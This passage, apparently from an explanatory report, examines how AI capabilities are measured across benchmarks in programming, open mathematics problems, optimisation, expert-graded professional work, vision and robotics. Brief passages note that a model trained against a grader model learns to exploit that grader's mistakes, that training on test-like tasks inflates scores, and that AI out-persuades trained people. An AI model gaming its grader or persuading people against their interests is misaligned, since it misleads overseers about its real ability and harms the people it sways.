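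OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, while the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. People can solve every game in the test, so a system that matches them scores close to the maximum. The test can therefore show that a system has caught up with people, but it can measure almost no progress beyond that.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and METR, was meant to leave much more room for agents to improve. An agent gets the manual and a working copy of an existing program, but not the source code. It has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. When the manual is unclear, the agent can run the working copy on an input and check the output.

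Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark at Epoch AI, chose this design because the tasks can be made much harder without changing the rules. The smallest programs have ten to a hundred lines of code, while the largest software people have built, such as the Linux kernel, has tens of millions.

Before the benchmark's release, the hardest task that agents could definitely complete was implementing CommonMark, a precise standard for turning simply formatted text into web pages. The reference program has about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rewrite it, but called the guess extremely speculative. Agents made substantial progress on programs of around 100,000 lines, such as Apple's configuration language Pkl, but did not finish them within about a billion tokens. Adamczewski thought they would probably finish if they could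 use more tokens.

He had intended the benchmark to be very hard, but agents completed many of its early tasks while he was still building it. He attributes their success partly to the precision of the tasks. An agent can keep comparing its program with the original, so it can always check what still doesn't work. This lets it keep working on a task for many times the amount of text it can hold at once, by repeatedly summarising what it has done.

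An agent may be able to complete a project of several weeks if the goal is exact and the feedback is immediate. But an agent that rebuilds a large program doesn't have to decide what the program should do, which can be a large part of making a new one.

In a more open project, Nicholas Carlini had agents at Anthropic write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents got far, but Adamczewski's impression is that they had begun to introduce new bugs when they tried to make the compiler more efficient. Carlini stopped at that point, after spending about $20,000 on computing, so nobody knows whether the agents had reached their limit.

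### A new ability or the same one for longer

AI agents may be completing longer tasks because they have gained a new kind of ability, or only because they can use their existing abilities for longer without going wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) leans towards the second explanation. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but rarely on tasks that took more than four hours. METR thought the models struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

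A simple model shows how much this explanation could account for. Suppose an agent has the same risk of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. A 50% horizon of four minutes, like GPT-4's, implies a risk of about 16% per minute. A horizon of 12 hours, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, implies about 0.1%. In this model, an agent could move from the first horizon to the second just by making fewer mistakes or by being more likely to notice and correct them.

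But the model also predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Claude failed more short tasks than it would have if accumulating mistakes were its only problem. Some tasks were probably hard for reasons that had little to do with their length, which fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI systems.

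The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain by task length. People can learn its puzzle games without instructions, but the leading models of March 2026 could solve almost none of them. Six months later, a model solved most of them on the standard harness. This looks like a new ability to work out rules by acting, although the second harness complicates that conclusion because its better memory for earlier moves added another 37 points. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, in which case the gain might not carry over to unfamiliar situations outside games.

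Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. It found no clear speedup on WeirdML V2, which sets unusual machine-learning problems and gives the model no external tools. We would expect this pattern if the recent gains came from training models to act and check their work. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

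Most of the growth in METR's horizons is consistent with agents becoming more reliable at skills they already had. As the arithmetic of ten-step and twenty-step tasks showed, that can be enough for agents to complete work they previously couldn't. But reliability alone doesn't enable agents to choose a good problem or recognise a promising idea, and the speedrun suggests that they had improved less at that.

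### The cost of harder tests

Every estimate above 16 hours requires new tasks, and researchers disagree about how long they can keep supplying them. In early 2026, one METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, calculated that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours. He expected collecting these human times to cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. By comparison, the whole GPQA benchmark cost about a hundred thousand dollars, a sum that surprised other academics.

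He was even more worried about time, since agents might master a benchmark before its makers had finished it. He expected that if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of Anthropic's tests for whether it could replace a junior researcher, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that it couldn't.

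Greg Burnham of Epoch takes nearly the opposite view and says we are almost living in a golden age of benchmarking. Models can do much more than they used to, so we can learn more from each good benchmark, even if benchmarks answer a smaller share of all the questions people have. He would judge the cost of benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, and by that standard a million dollars is very little.

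Burnham also thinks the pessimists are overreacting to a sudden improvement in programming agents. Many simple language tests became too easy with GPT-4, and some mathematics tests did with the first reasoning models, but people found harder ones both times. His rule of thumb is that people can still make a benchmark as long as there is a practical task they can't get an AI system to do after half a day of trying. To avoid spending six months on a test that is already too easy, he suggests trying a few of its hardest tasks on current models first.

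Adamczewski agrees that costs will rise but thinks the results will also become more valuable, because a team with the only working benchmark would be in great demand if every other test were saturated. AI also helps with the engineering. When pressed for a number, he guessed that it doubled his speed, though he admitted that people are bad at estimating this. For Epoch's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, the bottleneck is finding suitable problems, and Burnham doesn't think AI systems are very good at that yet.

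Epoch mainly wants to use benchmarks to describe and compare what AI systems can do, and even a test that models pass on the day of its release helps with that. The METR researcher instead wants to find an upper limit on what a system can do. Only failures can provide that limit, and only if they come from a lack of ability rather than a poor harness. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have been a badly misleading upper limit.

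METR's November suite supports Burnham's claim that harder tests are possible, since it appeared about six months after the old one had stopped giving reliable values for the best models. But METR can't keep solving the timing problem by spending more money. A hundred people working in parallel can attempt all 50 of the 32-hour tasks in a week, whereas a project that takes one person a year takes a year to time, however many people METR hires. If horizons double every four months, they will be eight times longer by the end of that year. For projects this long, researchers have to estimate the human time or use a test such as MirrorCode, which checks the work against the original program, so nobody needs to have done it by hand.

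## Tests with no human ceiling

A test can measure ability beyond the best human if its scoring doesn't depend on anyone having done the task before. Researchers can pose problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions they can check. They can score a quantity that can keep improving, such as a program's speed. They can also have AI systems compete with people or with each other.

### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

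A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is hard to find but easy to check, like the factors of a very large number. It is a square grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. For a long time nobody knew whether one existed, but a program can check a proposed grid by comparing only about 223,000 pairs of rows.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 problems after an expansion in July 2026. Each problem has its own program, called a verifier, that checks solutions. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a model gets four runs at each problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per run. A solution counts toward the headline total only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

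The benchmark has a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is. A verifier can confirm that an object works, but a problem is impossible if no such object exists. Epoch has estimated that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. If that range holds for all 50 problems, the highest possible score is between 30 and 45. In September, Epoch removed one problem because it had lost confidence that a small enough solution existed.

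It's also hard to decide which solutions to credit to AI. In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) provisionally lists the problem as solved by AI. That same month, Epoch credited humans with solving another problem, about a structure called the Mathieu group M23, because one of the solution's authors said the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear.

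In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and relabelled several earlier solutions. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. The number of problems "solved by AI" can therefore rise even when no new problems have been solved.

### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. FrontierMath Erdős covers some of these by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The problems come from a website that collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, picked the 68 conjectures he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A model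 can either prove or disprove each conjecture, so any false ones can still be solved.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

They then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. It solved three more conjectures, and the repeated attempts also showed how much luck is involved in a single one:

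| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A lead of two problems in 68 isn't statistically significant, so the official scores alone don't show that Astra was better than the other models. But Astra solved both problems on every attempt, so its success on them was hardly luck.

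The failures are less informative. Astra made between two and five attempts at most of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them, but even with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, and the average cost per solved problem rose from roughly $10,000 to $44,000.

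Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős, who had worked on the question since 1931, conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that in large enough sets, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

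Lean makes false solutions very unlikely, but it also makes the test harder. A model may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside the benchmark. An OpenAI model's proof about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page version could cite. A score of 3% may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability considerably.

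By 29 October, the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. The 25% is not comparable with the 3% from two months earlier, because the 17 solutions came from different systems with different budgets, after an unknown number of failed attempts.

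### First Proof

First Proof takes its ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. The contributors had already found short proofs but never posted them online, so every problem is solvable and no model can have seen the answer. Because specialists have already solved these problems, a system that solved all ten would show that it can match specialists on such problems, but not that it can surpass them.

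In the first round, the best publicly available models proved two of the ten statements in the organisers' own tests. Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight between them, but people had helped to choose the answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment, and that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

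The organisers ran the second round themselves, with four AI systems. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and at least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees also judged originality, clarity and citations, which Lean can't assess. Like journal referees, they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Their judgement makes the grades more informative but also more subjective, and referees must repeat the work for every new system.

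### Checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, many of them on open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That is very little compared with the years people have spent on some of the problems, but the figure leaves out failed attempts.

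OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on the same faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's claim that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

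By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. The rest depend on human checking, which has barely begun. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

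Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what the paper claims. In September, the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper.

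Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians are trying to understand a different proof from the one the computer checked.

The release is still strong evidence that AI can solve research problems that people had not solved. Some of the proofs passed a machine check, and people had worked for decades on several of the problems in Bloom's selection. The release is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant.

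Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because a group of results can cover more than one problem, the company left out solutions it considered minor, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect the model generated some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. If it did, it may have picked questions that suited its methods, and the 4,000 would be even less like a random sample of open problems.

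### A count of solutions is not a rate of progress

The number of open problems solved each month can change even when the model's ability doesn't. Suppose a new model can solve 30 of the 100 problems on a list, and its users find all 30 solutions in the first month and none in the second. Progress would appear to be rapid and then stop completely. The count could also rise in the second month because someone spent more money running the same model, as happened with the extra attempts at the Erdős problems.

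Problems also differ greatly in difficulty. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Many of the early successes were on obscure questions that could be solved with small changes to known methods. Astra's 3% was on much harder problems, which Bloom had deliberately chosen, so the small difference between the rates understates the improvement.

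Epoch selected its problems more carefully, but it later removed the first one that AI solved on FrontierMath: Open Problems because it wasn't notable enough for the benchmark. The problem was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The mathematicians who posed it had failed to prove it in 2019 and in several later attempts, and one of them rated it moderately interesting.

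One idea can also solve several problems. Seven of Bloom's 68 concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of numbers has a different sum. He would be surprised if a single insight solved all seven, but it could happen. Three more conjectures give 5, 6 and 7 as the answer to the same question about colouring the plane. Proving any one would disprove the other two and raise the score by three.

Unlike an exam question, an open problem can be used only once, because after someone publishes the solution, a later model may learn it in training. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but it removes the problems that were easiest for AI.

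A future model that could solve the 17 problems solved by October, plus two new ones, would score 19 of 68, or 28%, on the full list. With the 17 removed, it would score two of 51, or 4%. Older models would also score lower on the shorter list, so researchers could still tell which model was better, but they would have only a couple of solutions to go by.

A better way to measure progress is to run old and new models on the same untouched problems with the same budget, as Adamczewski and Bloom did. This shows whether one model can solve more problems than another, but not whether a solution contains an important new idea. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step. Mathematicians have to understand the proofs before they can judge whether the autumn's results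 did more than apply known techniques, and that may take months or years.

### Quantities to improve

Optimisation tasks can be reused because a system can try the same one again and get a better result. Epoch AI names three such benchmarks: AlgoTune, ALE-Bench and PostTrainBench.

AlgoTune tests how much a system can speed up numerical programs. Its score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which keeps a few very large gains from dominating. Speedups of 1, 2 and 10 have an ordinary average of 4.3 but a harmonic mean of 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/10) = 1.9. This is the overall speedup if the three programs originally took equally long to run.

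When researchers introduced AlgoTune in 2025, the best score was 1.72. The starting programs are mostly ordinary code from widely used libraries, and programmers may not have tried to make them as fast as possible. So even a much higher score wouldn't show that a system is better than the best human programmers.

ALE-Bench has a much clearer human comparison. It uses past contests from the Japanese site AtCoder, in which people write programs for tasks that are too hard to solve perfectly, such as planning delivery routes. The benchmark calculates where the AI's program would have ranked among the human entries and converts that rank into a rating. A program that narrowly beats every human entry would get about the same rating as one that wins easily, but the raw contest scores still show the difference.

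AI systems have also entered the live contests. One from OpenAI came second to a human in AtCoder's invitation-only final in July 2025, and an agent from Sakana AI won a regular contest that December against about 800 people. One contest is too few to establish who is better in general, but these results put AI around the top human level in this kind of programming before the models of 2026 appeared.

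PostTrainBench tests AI agents on one part of AI research, improving a language model after pretraining. An agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained and has ten hours on a single graphics processor to raise the model's score on a given test. The final score is an average over several models and tests. In early 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers trained and released.

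The developers had far more time and computing power, but they wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent could concentrate on one test. On a test of using software tools, an agent raised one model to 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version. The best agents have improved a lot since then, so the overall gap is probably smaller now. Epoch sees no reason for progress to stop at 51.1%.

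These tasks have limits too. Every delivery problem has a shortest possible route, and a program can't finish before it has read its input. For many tasks nobody knows the limit, so a score that stops rising can be as hard to interpret as it is on an ordinary test.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Scoring a direct contest requires knowing who did better, but not the best possible answer. In chess, Elo ratings can therefore keep measuring improvement well beyond human level. Outside games, contests can also test claims that AI won't get much better than people.

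In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that irreducible uncertainty leaves little room to improve on what good forecasters already achieve. They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

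One tournament win, like the one an AI system achieved in 2026, can't refute the forecasting claim, because luck can decide the ranking. Someone would come first even if several hundred entrants were equally skilled, and a surprise election result can affect many questions at once. The questions also have to be geopolitical, and the AI has to beat trained teams with tools, since individuals without tools are easier to beat. A clear lead over such teams in several tournaments would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

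The evidence on persuasion challenges them more. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both comparison groups were trained, as the prediction requires, and the difference in fundraising is large enough to be meaningful.

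But the predicted limit concerns persuading people to do things they have a reason to resist, such as handing their savings to a swindler. People may be glad they gave to charity, and changing their opinion in a debate may not harm them. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment with serious stakes, so the exact prediction may remain untested. The results do refute the broader idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be.

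### When nobody can grade the answer

Contests, proofs and measured quantities work because the result doesn't depend on an expert's opinion, but in many other fields it does. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines testing chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked from 1970 until the late 1990s. After that, the programs would have lost marks for good moves that the grandmasters didn't understand.

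Medicine could have the same problem. Suppose doctors examine 1,000 scans and find cancer in 50, but ten of the other patients have tumours that no doctor can see. A system that copies the doctors scores 100%, while one that correctly finds all 60 cancers scores 99%, because the answer key counts ten of its diagnoses as false alarms. As Manheim points out, those ten patients may develop visible cancer a year later, but somebody would have to go back and check.

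A better treatment is even harder to recognise than a better diagnosis. If a system recommends a drug that doctors consider unsuitable, they will probably reject it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

Manheim's argument applies more strongly to some expert judgments than to others. People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have found themselves, especially if the system explains it. A doctor who missed a tumour may see it once someone points it out. The argument is strongest where experts can't understand even the explanation and testing the answer is slow, dangerous or expensive.

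One partial solution is to check whether a system's answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and tried it on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. For example, the world record for the 100 metres can't get slower. If a system predicts a record of 9.5 seconds for 2030 and 9.6 seconds for 2035, at least one of the predictions is wrong, and we can tell without waiting until 2030. The researchers found that GPT-4 made inconsistent forecasts of this kind about sports records.

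Consistency doesn't prove that the answers are correct. A system that predicts a record of 9.0 seconds for every year from 2030 onwards passes the check, although the forecast is almost certainly wrong. Contradictions show that a system has made a mistake, but the check can miss a mistake that the system makes everywhere.

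## Tests of judgement and of visual and physical tasks

Most professional work is harder to check than a proof in Lean but easier to assess than an unfamiliar medical treatment. An informed person can tell a good market analysis from a bad one, but it takes time, and a colleague may disagree. This makes such work hard to use for training or testing models. Tasks that involve seeing or moving things are often simpler to score, but models that learned mainly from text started further behind on them. Progress in both areas may be slower than in programming and mathematics, or only harder to see.

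### Slow progress and hidden progress

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Scoring a million attempts takes little time if a program can do it, but if an expert needs half an hour for each, it takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Companies can train a second model to predict the experts' scores, but the model being trained then learns to produce whatever the second model rates highly, including answers it rates highly by mistake.

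We therefore expect faster progress on tasks with checkable answers. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described reasoning models in 2025 as a major advance, particularly on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. Epoch AI found a speedup concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

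But most tests favour the same tasks. Naam argues that researchers who need to mark success or failure mechanically end up with tasks that are more clear-cut than real work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models. A company that trains its models on similar tasks can raise their scores without improving them as much at ordinary work. To prevent this, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which it considers hard.

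Tests graded by experts avoid some of this, but they can easily miss an improvement. Suppose an old model's work is better than a professional's on 50% of tasks and a new model's on 60%. With perfect grading, it takes about 190 tasks per model for that difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If graders pick the wrong winner 20% of the time, the new model's measured rate falls to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, while the old model's stays at 50%. Detecting the improvement then takes about 530 tasks per model. A study with 100 tasks would probably find no significant difference.

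### METR's evaluation-design and philosophy tasks

METR's November update included two kinds of judgement task relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

According to the same article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The article doesn't define the bar, but one plausible explanation is that a design can clear it without being useful. For example, a design might be coherent and feasible but not measure anything METR wants to know.

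It also doesn't give the number of designs METR scored, and "not one" is much stronger evidence if that number is large. At the 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% if none of ten designs is useful, but only about 3% if none of 100 is.

A yes-or-no verdict can also hide improvement. If a useful evaluation needs five things to be right, and a model gets each one right half the time, about 3% of its designs will be useful. If it improves to 70% on each, about 17% will be. In a batch of ten, the better model would still produce no useful design about 16% of the time. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" may therefore be a better guide to the direction of progress than the count of useful designs.

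The philosophy task may be related to Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, one of five tasks that METR (2026) used two months earlier in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. That task is based on a dataset of arguments that people have rated. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days and could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

A model can score above human level on a test of this kind. Suppose two people's ratings of the same arguments have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that captured everything the raters have in common, and none of their quirks, would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with each person's ratings, so it would predict them better than another person could. If METR measures agreement with human raters in this way, a ceiling on the test doesn't explain the models' shortfall.

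Models' weakness at rating arguments could also slow down their training. A company that wants to use reinforcement learning on philosophical or strategic writing needs something to score the attempts, and a model is much cheaper than an expert. But if models rate arguments worse than people do, they will reward some bad arguments.

### Professional work graded by experts

Two tests of AI on paid work gave very different results in 2025. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September, with tasks written by professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects that freelancers had completed for clients.

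| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| What counts as success | an expert in the occupation prefers the AI's work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
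| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later result | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The GDPval scores come from 220 of the tasks. Graders compared the two pieces of work without being told which was the AI's. Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%, or 55% if 10% of comparisons ended in a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore a little below parity at launch, and GPT-5.4 was well above it by OpenAI's own figures.

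Human graders on GDPval agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. If each grader independently picked the wrong winner in 20% of cases, we would expect them to agree 68% of the time, so the earlier example of noisy grading is plausible. OpenAI also found that Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. A client may reasonably care about both, but a grader's preference for better-looking slides is weak evidence that the analysis in them is sound.

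Both tests compare the AI with a human professional, so the standard of success explains only part of the difference. The type of material also contributes. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and the task description supplies the context. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architecture, product design and video games, where a model has to produce and inspect visual material in many file formats. In the index's launch results, evaluators often found incomplete work or damaged files, and nearly half of the failures involved poor quality.

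Long projects also give a model more opportunities to fail. If a project has five parts and the client rejects it when any one of them is bad, a model that does each part acceptably half the time will complete 3% of projects. At 84% per part, it will complete 42%. These completion rates are close to the launch and latest scores on the Remote Labor Index. Real projects don't have five independent parts, so the match is a coincidence, but the example shows how steady improvement on the parts could produce a sudden rise in completed projects.

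By OpenAI's figures, models have already overtaken professionals on GDPval. They are still behind on the Remote Labor Index but are catching up, and Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score. Companies have had a year to prepare for this kind of work, so part of the gain may not extend to freelance projects that look different. But many of the projects required visual work that no program can fully grade, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% suggests that models can improve even where answers aren't fully checkable.

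Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval, for example, includes no back-and-forth with a client, which Yao finds missing from most benchmarks. So a score of 83% doesn't mean a model can do 83% of these jobs.

### Research that the experts rejected

Evaluations of research give the model more to decide. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

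Two cases can't establish a success rate. Major AI conferences also turn down roughly three quarters of submissions, and if the authors had been equally strict, they would have rejected both of two typical human papers 56% of the time. They had also worked on the same questions, which made them well-informed judges but may have led them to favour their own approach. The study does show that an agent can carry out all the technical work on a research question and still produce something that specialists don't accept.

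Anthropic found a similar split when scientists used Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, to work on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. According to the system card, the company's safety report on the model, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

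But no report had ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the system card, which Zvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Anthropic considers the model highly capable at literature review and computational analysis.

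The estimate of 15 days measures how much work the model saved, which nearly doubled from one model to the next. But the feasibility scores, which measure whether the plan would work, stayed low. A company that tracked only working time would see rapid progress. The scores are for teams of people working with a model, so the model may not be responsible for all the bad ideas. Some participants also had technical problems with the software around the model.

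### Visual and spatial tasks

Visual tests can have answers that are as easy to check as those in a mathematics exam. In Epoch AI's furniture test, the manual determines the step in which each part first appears, so disagreement among judges can't explain the top models' score of around 40%. Epoch thinks the test may measure an ability that matters in more important tasks, but the test used only one piece of furniture and has no strong human baseline. Epoch also hasn't reported a second round with newer models, so the test can't show whether the gap is closing.

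In December 2024, researchers led by Jihan Yang introduced a more systematic test, VSI-Bench, which has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. For example, a model watches a video of a walk through a flat and then must say how many chairs there were, whether the stove was to the left of the sofa, or how to get from the bed to the door. People averaged 79% on a sample of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45% on the full set.

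People were far better than the models at working out directions and routes, but not much better at estimating distances and sizes in metres, which people also find hard. The researchers attributed about 71% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors to spatial reasoning rather than to misidentifying objects or misunderstanding the question. The model could often identify what was in a room but not work out where things were in relation to each other.

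Those scores are nearly two years old, so they describe only where models started. Clock reading, which most children learn at primary school, gives a better idea of the pace. ClockBench tests models on 180 analogue clocks, with questions that include telling the time. When it appeared in September 2025, people read the clocks correctly 89% of the time and the best model 13%. Stanford's AI Index of 2026 put the best model at about 50%, which means models closed almost half of the gap in well under a year.

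Clock reading is a narrow skill, and companies can easily generate millions of pictures of clocks for training, so the improvement might not help a model find its way around a flat. But Epoch AI's website also lists visual understanding among the abilities that improved rapidly over twelve months, and Epoch's staff describe visual and spatial reasoning as growing fast from a lower base. They think one person can still create an informative visual test in about a week. Text-only reasoning tests that models fail have become much harder to make, which suggests that models' visual reasoning was still well behind their text-only reasoning in May 2026.

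### Controlling robots

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, on RoboDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 did better than the other leading models Anthropic ran in the same harness, and better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

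Anthropic's video shows Fable 5.2 controlling physical robots as they solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. The company says the model has improved substantially even on robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. If so, the gains come at least partly from abilities the model learned from other training. A test of language or programming would not have revealed these gains.

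The announcement doesn't compare the robots with people, so we can't tell from it how close they are to human level. A video also doesn't show how often the robot failed before it got the cap off. A worker who unscrews bottle caps needs to succeed almost every time and to notice when a bottle is slipping. Beating most specialised systems would be less impressive if those systems were unreliable.

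Simulation makes robots easier to train. A program can track the position of every object in a simulated room, so it can check immediately whether the robot has put the cup on the shelf. If each attempt takes a minute, ten physical robots running nonstop can make 14,400 attempts a day, while ten thousand simulated robots can make 14.4 million. A simulated task of this kind is as verifiable as a programming task, but real objects bend, slip and break in ways that a simulator may not reproduce.

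Robots therefore seem to be improving, but how far they are from human level is unknown. A useful comparison would give people the same camera images and remote controls as the model, then count successes and time each attempt. Otherwise, a person using their own hands would have the advantage of touch as well as better judgement.

### A lasting limit or a lag

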